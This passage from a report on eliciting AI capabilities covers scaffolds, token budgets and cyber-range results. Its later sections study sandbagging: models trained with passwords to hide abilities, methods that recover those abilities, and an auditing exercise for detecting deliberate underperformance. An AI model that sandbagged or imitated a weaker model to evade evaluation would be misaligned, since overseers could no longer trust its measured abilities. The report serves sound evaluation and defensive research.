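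A scaffold that suits one model may hold back another. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. Using one scaffold for every model can therefore underelicit some models much more than others, even though it looks fair. An evaluator could tune a separate scaffold for each model, but this takes more labour and makes the scores harder to compare. A less laborious precaution is to run each new model in at least two quite different scaffolds on the development set. If the scores are close, the choice of scaffold probably matters little for that model on those tasks. If they differ by 20 points, the evaluator should find out why before reporting either score.

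## Experiments that change the token budget

An evaluator can also change only the number of tokens the agent may use, keeping the model and scaffold fixed. This takes less skill than designing a better agent, since it mostly involves changing a setting and paying for more tokens. Larger budgets have raised scores by more than ten percentage points on some tests and made almost no difference on others.

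### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks, and compared the human working time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The token count rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

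AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the exponent implies, since a 40-hour week should need only 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. The trend is a fair guide to which tasks a token cap will cut off first, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing the cap.

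Suppose an agent needs two million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, and cannot complete two of the ten tasks in a test however long it runs. The evaluator tests it with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, then again with a cap of 20 million.

| Human time | Tokens the agent needs | Result with 2.5 million | Result with 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 170,000 | Solved | Solved |
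| 10 minutes | 330,000 | Solved | Solved |
| 15 minutes | 500,000 | Solved | Solved |
| 30 minutes | 1 million | Solved | Solved |
| 45 minutes | Beyond the agent | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| 1 hour | 2 million | Solved | Solved |
| 2 hours | 4 million | Ran out of tokens | Solved |
| 4 hours | 8 million | Ran out of tokens | Solved |
| 8 hours | Beyond the agent | Ran out of tokens | Ran out of tokens |
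| 16 hours | 32 million | Ran out of tokens | Ran out of tokens |

With the larger token cap, the agent solves seven tasks instead of five. Both additional tasks are longer than an hour. The agent solves five of the six shorter tasks at either cap.

The evaluator doesn't see the second column. With 20 million tokens, the eight-hour and 16-hour runs end the same way, although the agent would have finished one of them with 32 million tokens and could never have finished the other. The evaluator can, however, count the runs that ran out of tokens. Four ran out at the smaller cap, so the score with unlimited tokens could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Two ran out at the larger cap, which narrows the range to between 70% and 90%.

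### The cyber study by AISI and Irregular

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep token caps low. Agents lost track of long jobs and recovered badly from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly made failed attempts longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a test of whether this was still true. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on a selection of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used context compaction, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns and managed context in a similar way. Some of the models were released before November 2025 and others during that month.

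All the models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators in this field usually allowed.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. To show what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. Testing can therefore become too expensive well before the success rate stops rising.

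Attempts at these budgets were still fairly cheap. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 for easy challenges, up to $20 for most others and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $7,000 per model, much less than a team's wages for a month of elicitation. Money alone is a weak reason for a low cap when testing whether a model is dangerous. Calendar time may be a better reason, because long runs also need test environments that stay up for the whole attempt.

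Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 20 attempts at a hard task produce one success for $20 under a low cap, eight for $80 under a medium cap and nine for $180 under a high cap. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and $20, so the medium cap is the right choice for estimating what such attacks would cost on average. But an attacker whose target is worth millions would pay for the high cap to get the ninth success. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore go above the cap with the lowest cost per success.

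The study covered only hacking, had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same effect appears in other subject areas. They ran five more benchmarks and combined the results with existing AISI data from two cyber tests. The study covers 12 models, with at most ten on any one benchmark.

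In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 attempted each task ten times in the same ReAct scaffold. Token budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million, depending on the benchmark. The scaffold compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as solved if any of them was correct. An automatic check ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

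The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the study's larger one. Where published limits varied, it uses the most generous.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
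| Terminal-Bench 2.0: command-line work | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard: medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are also the least certain. Each varied by ten points or more either way across the models, and a gain of 11.7 points on FrontierMath amounts to between one and two tasks. The usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam covers only the text the model writes, but McFadyen and colleagues also counted everything it read, so their starting limit is a little stricter than normal, which may inflate the gain.

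The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting token budget. The benchmark sets time limits rather than token limits, and the 7.3 million tokens in the table correspond to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, but doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. The two results can both be right if most of the improvement comes between 1 million and 7 million tokens. Raising the budget past 7 million would then add little, but an evaluator with a small budget would miss most of the improvement.

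A flat result can also mean that agents never used the extra tokens. In the HealthBench runs without feedback, every attempt ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, so none came close to 10 million tokens. Repeated answers also ended 92% of such runs on SWE-Bench Pro, but about a third of those on Terminal-Bench used their whole budget. Agents might improve on HealthBench with a scaffold that pushed them to try something new. But the flat curve may be accurate, because agents have no way to test an answer in a medical conversation.

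McFadyen and colleagues checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the cap. They took the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

They counted a model as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All six models met this threshold on Terminal-Bench, as did all ten on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, where the cap was 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, because it requires a gain of only about 0.3 points (log10(2) ≈ 0.3) in the last doubling of the budget. On Terminal-Bench, where each curve rests on 430 runs, two runs that succeed only in that last doubling are enough. The finding rules out the claim that these scores had reached their maximum, but it does not show that a slightly higher cap would have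 revealed much more ability.

Newer models gained more from large token budgets, so a cap that was high enough for one generation can be too low for the next. The larger gains came mostly from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. AISI also found that they did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

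### Repeated answers and feedback

Part of the improvement came from letting agents answer more than once. In half of the runs, the scaffold told the agent whether each answer was right, or on HealthBench how many points it had earned. In the other half it replied only that it had saved the answer. These are the gains from an agent's first answer to its best one:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
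|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on the chance of eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

A score with feedback is hard to compare with a score from a single attempt because the agent no longer has to judge its own work. If a model picks at random among five plausible answers, one of which is right, it will succeed 20% of the time on a single attempt. If the scaffold reports when an answer is wrong, the model can try all five and succeed every time, though its knowledge of the subject is the same. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but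 an open-ended question can still have only a few likely answers.

Counting the best of several answers is generous even without feedback, because the agent might list all five candidates and get credit for one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored these runs by the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

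Whether an evaluator should allow feedback depends on whether the person using the model would have it. A hacker can tell whether a stolen password works, so it is realistic to tell the agent when it has found the right flag. Someone following a model's advice on a chemical process might need weeks of laboratory work to discover a mistake, and the mistake could kill them. For that threat, the model's first answer matters much more than the best of twelve. If evaluators publish both scores, readers don't have to guess which one applies.

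### One long run or several short ones

Evaluators can also spend tokens on several separate attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of at least one success in n attempts. If p is 0.3, that chance is 51% in two attempts, 66% in three, 83% in five and 97% in ten.

In this calculation, the total budget grows with every attempt. If the total is fixed, adding attempts leaves fewer tokens for each one, and p falls. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time with 100 million tokens but only 10% of the time with 50 million. Two attempts at 50 million give a 19% chance of at least one success, so a single run of 100 million is the better use of the budget.

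McFadyen and colleagues made the same comparison with real runs, testing one run at the full budget against ten runs at a tenth of the budget each. Ten short runs raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they counted a response as solved if it scored above the median. The gains were six points on Terminal-Bench and about three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Splitting the budget helps more on questions that need a fresh idea than on tasks where an agent has to build on its earlier work.

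Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. In this comparison, the agent gets credit if any of the ten runs succeeds, which is realistic only if someone can recognise the correct result.

### The Last Ones

The best example of a task that needs one long run is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for multi-step attacks) that AISI built. The Decoder describes it as a network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with no passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it can take data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

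Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports three completions in ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token cap, and AISI expected it to improve with a larger budget.

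According to AISI, no model it tested finished the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions, however many times it was repeated. In the formula, p is zero at that budget, so ten attempts would all fail even though together they use as many tokens as one attempt at 100 million. The step count would still have given some warning because, unlike a pass-or-fail score, it credits partial progress.

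With three completions in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 29% to more than 99%. There is even less evidence on the older models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and two of OpenAI's Codex models), which each had only five runs beyond 10 million tokens.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which the earlier checkpoint could not finish. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, up from two in an earlier report. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six in ten on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but finishing Cooling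 Tower is better evidence that the model had improved. An evaluator comparing results at two token budgets must check that both came from the same checkpoint.

The range is also easier than many real networks. It has no defenders, and the agent pays no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Why AISI keeps a small cap for its time horizons

AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates cyber time horizons, even though it knows that this understates what models can do. It keeps the cap constant so that it can compare new models with old ones. It also needs the cap because it defines a horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, and without the cap the newest models would stay above 80% at every length in the test.

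The cap has only partly prevented this. Six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The capped results suggest that models don't always need millions of tokens for each hour of human work, and that the newest models can use far fewer than the trend predicts.

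The small cap makes the estimated horizon much shorter. When AISI later recalculated the 80% horizon at 50 million tokens, it rose from about two hours to 14 hours for the leading models, and from 40 minutes to four hours for one recent model. The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because the suite's longest task was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026, and an estimate beyond the longest task depends heavily on the shape of the curve the analyst chooses.

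The cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the most recent year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller. A constant cap holds newer models back more than older ones because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Results under the cap are therefore comparable over time only as a measure of what models do with 2.5 million tokens.

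The time-horizon figure is useful for showing how much hacking ability a small sum buys, but it would be the wrong figure for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. AISI doesn't rely on it for that, and allows up to 50 million tokens on its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges. Readers who see only the time-horizon chart may mistake it for an estimate of the most a model can do.

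### METR's different result with Opus 4.5

When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's measured time horizon barely changed. METR had suspected that 8 million tokens were too few because its plot of score against token budget had not clearly levelled off by that point. The plot estimated the score at each smaller budget by counting every run that had not finished within that budget as a failure.

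A rising line on this kind of chart is therefore only a reason to investigate. METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left, and an agent that is running low may submit whatever it has, which produces a burst of answers just before the cap. With 32 million tokens, the same agent might take longer to reach the same answers. Conversely, an agent with 50 million tokens has no need to hurry, so it may make less progress in its first 2.5 million than it would have under a 2.5-million-token cap.

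The two organisations tested different budget ranges. METR raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, while AISI's recalculated horizons raise it from 2.5 million to 50 million. In AISI's earlier study, the rise from 10 million to 50 million made only about 8% of tasks newly solvable. If 8 million tokens were already enough for nearly every METR task that Opus 4.5 could solve, more tokens would make little difference. METR described its result as preliminary and gave no figures, and its horizons have wide error margins, so a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

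Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the remaining gap in results. McFadyen and colleagues' data include Opus 4.5 in a ReAct scaffold on both hacking tasks and SWE-Bench Pro. It was still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking tasks, but on SWE-Bench Pro the six models gained an average of only 0.3 points beyond the usual budget. AISI cites METR's findings as a sign that the benefit of larger token budgets may not extend to all software engineering.

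Larger token budgets can also help on software tasks. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models could not on work that would take an engineer weeks. An agent rebuilding a program can compare its version with the original and keep correcting it, so the benefit of a larger budget may depend more on whether the agent can check its progress than on whether the task involves hacking.

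Differences between models explain less. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, the month AISI began to see models make good use of very large token budgets, and it benefited from them on AISI's tasks. A later model might still gain from 32 million tokens on METR's suite, even though Opus 4.5 did not.

METR's rerun used Claude Code, whereas AISI's evidence comes from ReAct agents. This difference could matter partly because scaffolds use tokens at different rates. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that its scaffold for long tasks raised a Qwen model's average consumption from 10.7 million to 34.3 million tokens per task but lowered that of Claude Opus. The paper attributes these opposite effects to how many rounds of work and recovery each model needs. A cap of 20 million tokens would be well above Qwen's average in the old scaffold but well below it in the new one.

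The effect of a larger budget also depends on what happens after a wrong answer. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment and in AISI's hacking tests, a wrong answer doesn't end the run, so the agent can keep using its budget. An agent that decides too early that it has finished, as Opus 4.5 sometimes did in Claude Code, gains nothing from the 24 million tokens it never uses. The larger budget would then help only with a scaffold that made the agent continue.

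No experiment has separated these explanations. A fairly small study could do so by running Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, with budgets of 8 million and 32 million tokens, on tasks from both organisations. Until then, METR's result is good evidence that one model in one scaffold had enough tokens for one set of tasks. It would be a mistake to treat 8 million tokens as a safe budget for a new model or a long cyberattack.

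### Reporting performance against spending

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of scores against computation instead of one score at one budget. Of the 61 published sources they reviewed, 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't say how many answers an agent could submit. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative" budget, beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model complete harder tasks.

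A curve plotted against tokens is still difficult to interpret, because tokens cost different amounts for different models and few readers know whether 50 million tokens is a lot. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure in dollars called the expenditure horizon. It applies to problems where people and agents try to improve a number, such as the speed of a program. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

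If people need c dollars for each 1% of improvement, and an agent achieves A(x) percent after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

A(x) = x / c

This works as long as the agent makes quick progress at first and then stops improving sooner than people do, so that the two lines cross.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To estimate c, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and saved 9.8% in total. It also had a language model estimate the work behind the other contributions, then raised those estimates because the model's estimates for the six known improvements were too low. METR arrived at about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400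 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500.

Six models then worked on the problem alone for up to five days, with as much as $10,000 each for tokens and computing time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions. The other four had expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, after making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a gain of about 1%. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of these two models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

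The answer depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption multiplies Opus's horizon by 120 and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it presumably relies on Opus finding little more beyond that spending. METR's interviews leave out the work of researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed, which suggests that $2,500 is too low. The underlying curve of improvement against dollars does not depend on this assumption and is probably more useful to publish.

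Compared with a time horizon, the measure makes the budget explicit and gives credit for partial success. METR's harness also pushed agents to continue when they tried to stop early, so the curve is less likely to flatten because an agent stopped early. But the measure needs a problem with room for steady improvement and good data on what people achieve. It also stops working once agents beat people at every budget, which is when a safety evaluator would most want a measurement.

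Few tests of dangerous abilities fit this description, but evaluators could still compare costs. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a 20-hour human attack on The Last Ones would cost $3,000. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for AISI's earlier runs on the range. If an attempt costs $80 and three in ten succeed, each completed attack costs about $270. Mythos Preview may cost more to run than the earlier models, but at five times the price, each completed attack would cost about $1,330, less than half the cost of the human expert.

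## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

An experiment with a better scaffold or a larger token budget can show that an earlier score was too low, but not how much ability the new score still misses. Researchers can get round this by hiding an ability themselves. They train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without using the password. The score with the password supplies the true value that ordinary tests lack, so they can calculate how much a method recovered:

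share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it and 65% after elicitation, then elicitation has recovered 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 75%.

The same models help researchers study a more worrying cause of low scores, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. Sandbagging could also arise by accident, since training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only conceal it, or because a model has acquired a goal that a high score would threaten. METR has looked for sandbagging in OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but researchers have no password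 that would reveal a real model's hidden abilities, so they can't check their conclusions that way.

### The first password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method with models of about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which gives no help with the problem itself. This matters because a prompt can supply an ability as well as reveal it. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional reveals the ability it already has, while pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt adds to that ability.

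They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, without the password:

| Task | Locked model | Weaker model it imitated | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Well below the score with the password |
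| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Close to the score with the password, but only after a few hundred demonstrations |

On tasks with long answers, one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because a one-letter answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each branch had its own password.

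Poor demonstrations were a bigger problem than few demonstrations. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, outperformed it but often remained far below their true ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's on Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Explaining errors in code was also difficult, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well, even though they were good. Demonstrations from the original strong model closed most of the gap.

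An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, repeating this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining errors, but it worked poorly in mathematics because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. If a model solves 10% of the problems, all 64 selected answers can be correct, but if it solves 0.5%, only about three are correct and the other 61 train it to make mistakes. Brief fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations beforehand often helped, because it gave the model more successes to build on.

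*Exploration Hacking* (2026) found the same contrast in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. About 100 steps of fine-tuning on demonstrations fully restored the model's strongly locked coding ability, but reinforcement learning did not.

### Later comparisons of elicitation methods

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal calculations while it runs. It used password-locked models and added a tougher kind, "circuit-broken" models, in which training scrambles the internal calculations behind the hidden ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reports that prompting alone brought out the true ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked when the circuit-broken model had to write code. Steering failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

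An August 2026 paper disputes the finding on steering. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each layer of a model turns the text it is processing into a long list of numbers. They compared these lists when the model was answering honestly and when it was underperforming, and took the average difference as a direction, v. They then changed the list h at a few selected layers:

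new h = h − (h · v)v + t v

The subtraction removes the list's value along v, and the last term replaces it with t, the value from honest answers. This edit recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing the weights. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked setting to its honest one, then rose sharply. A smaller change, as in earlier attempts at steering, could easily stop short of that point.

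The edit also recovered 94% and 99% on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on Gemma-2-9B, and it couldn't restore coherent answers from a circuit-broken model. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues obtained the honest values by running the model with the password, but an evaluator who had the password could use it instead of the edit. They also found that the direction differed almost completely between models told to underperform and models trained to do so, so an evaluator who doesn't know the cause of a low score may not be able to reuse a direction found in another case.

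A cruder approach is to add a little random noise to a model's weights, which may disable the underperformance before it damages the ability itself. Mahran describes a 2025 study by Tice and colleagues in which noise raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and test where the model had been instructed to do badly, and also in two password-locked models. But it failed on all 11 of Le and colleagues' locked models. Noise may therefore be better at disrupting an instruction than at undoing a trained habit, although the two locked models that improved are evidence against a simple rule.

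Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested a more targeted method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They prompted four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to underperform and looked for attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the text) whose activity became less connected to that of related heads. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered more ability than switching off randomly chosen ones in all 16 comparisons, and lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 points. This method also requires a comparison with the same model answering honestly. They report that the same signal improved existing methods, including some that change the weights, in experiments on the models from *The Elicitation Game*. Those methods must have left some ability hidden, so fine-tuning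 may not always recover nearly all of a model's hidden ability.

### AISI's detection exercise

These studies measure how well a method recovers an ability that the researchers know is there. An evaluator with a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which AISI, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, recreated this uncertainty. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that underperformed unless given a password. The other three did not deliberately underperform, though two had odd habits such as switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests.

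The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. These are its estimates of the chance that each model was underperforming:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
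| Oak | Underperforms only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the team was right about one model in five, and even wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. With training, it was right about two. The extreme percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one.

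Most of the team's mistakes in the first phase came from relying on prompting results. The team expected a good prompt to help sandbagging models much more than honest ones, but some honest models improved more than Cedar, which was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with extra layers that did nothing. It appeared to be a larger model, so its ordinary weaknesses looked suspicious. Measurements of internal activity pointed to Cedar, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

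Asking models directly whether they underperformed on purpose works no better. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model, wrongly answered yes to three of 11 such questions, and a smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six.

Fine-tuning was much more successful. The team took one transcript of a Claude model solving a test problem and trained a model on it repeatedly. Every time, Cedar scored higher than it had with the password. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try this on hacking puzzles. A later check showed that Oak would have gained about 35 points on the puzzles, which would probably have exposed it. Training on other subjects brought out Cedar's hidden abilities but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking, so an evaluator who can't produce a demonstration of the dangerous task may miss a narrow case of sandbagging. Teaching the models to stop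 refusing harmful requests didn't help with either Cedar or Oak.

Oak's password raised its score on those puzzles by only 13 points. The other 22 or so points of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better use of the tools. Honest models also improved after one demonstration. Baobab, for example, gained ten points on a set of hard science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. A large gain after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence that the first score understated what the fine-tuned model can do, but poor evidence of sandbagging.

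This confusion may not matter much for judging whether a model is dangerous. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whether the first score was low because the ability was deliberately hidden or because the prompt was poor. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely fine-tune models on the tested tasks as a precaution, without first proving that anything is wrong. The cause matters more for deciding whether to trust the model or its developer. The exercise involved only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, so it can't provide an error rate for evaluators in general.

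### Why changing the weights can reveal more than watching

Suppose a locked model and a weak model give the same reply to every question. They will have the same score, for example 40%, and no judge can tell them apart by reading their transcripts. Fine-tuning both on one correct demonstration may then raise the locked model's score to 75% and the weak model's to only 45%, because training acts on the weights, and the two models have different weights.

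Mahran turns the first half of this example into a theorem. B(x) is one model's reply to an input x, and C(x) is a weaker model's. If the first model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the weaker one can, some way of replying makes B(x) = C(x) for every x. Any score or verdict based only on those replies is then the same for both models, even with a more perceptive judge or harder questions, as long as the replies remain identical. Mahran concludes that a developer who uses behaviour alone to argue that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating with the test.

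The result depends on several assumptions:

- The reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. Any randomness counts as part of the input.
- The imitation is exact. The theorem shows that a suitable way of replying exists, but not that a real model could compute it, would know enough about the weaker model to copy it, or would do so.
- The evaluator sees only replies. Measurements of internal activity fall outside the theorem, though finding nothing with them doesn't prove that an ability is absent.
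- The model stays the same. Fine-tuning, or adding noise to the weights, produces a different model.

In practice, exactness is the weakest of these. Prompting unlocked some of the models in *The Elicitation Game*, so those models didn't imitate a weak model perfectly. A difference in replies is still hard to interpret, because it shows only that the model isn't identical to the weak one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work, which requires the lock to be easier to remove than the ability behind it. Mahran suggests that a lock usually occupies a small part of the weights, which would explain why one demonstration can undo it. This is plausible for locks that researchers add after the main training, but the paper has no experiments of its own to test it.

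The theorem is less discouraging about ordinary underelicitation, where a model scores low because its prompts or tools are poor. Such a model isn't trying to match a weaker one, so better prompts and tools may well show that it is more capable. More elicitation effort is therefore a reasonable response to an honest model's low score, but it provides much less assurance if the model might be sandbagging.

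### What artificial locks can say about ordinary tests

A deliberately locked ability may be easier to elicit than one a model fails to show for ordinary reasons. The researchers have usually just trained the model to do the task well, so it can readily produce the right answers once something disrupts the lock. On two of the four tasks in the 2024 study, even fine-tuning on a few of the weaker model's poor answers slightly raised the score. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start, and those needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. They consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging, because a natural ability may be much less prominent in the model.

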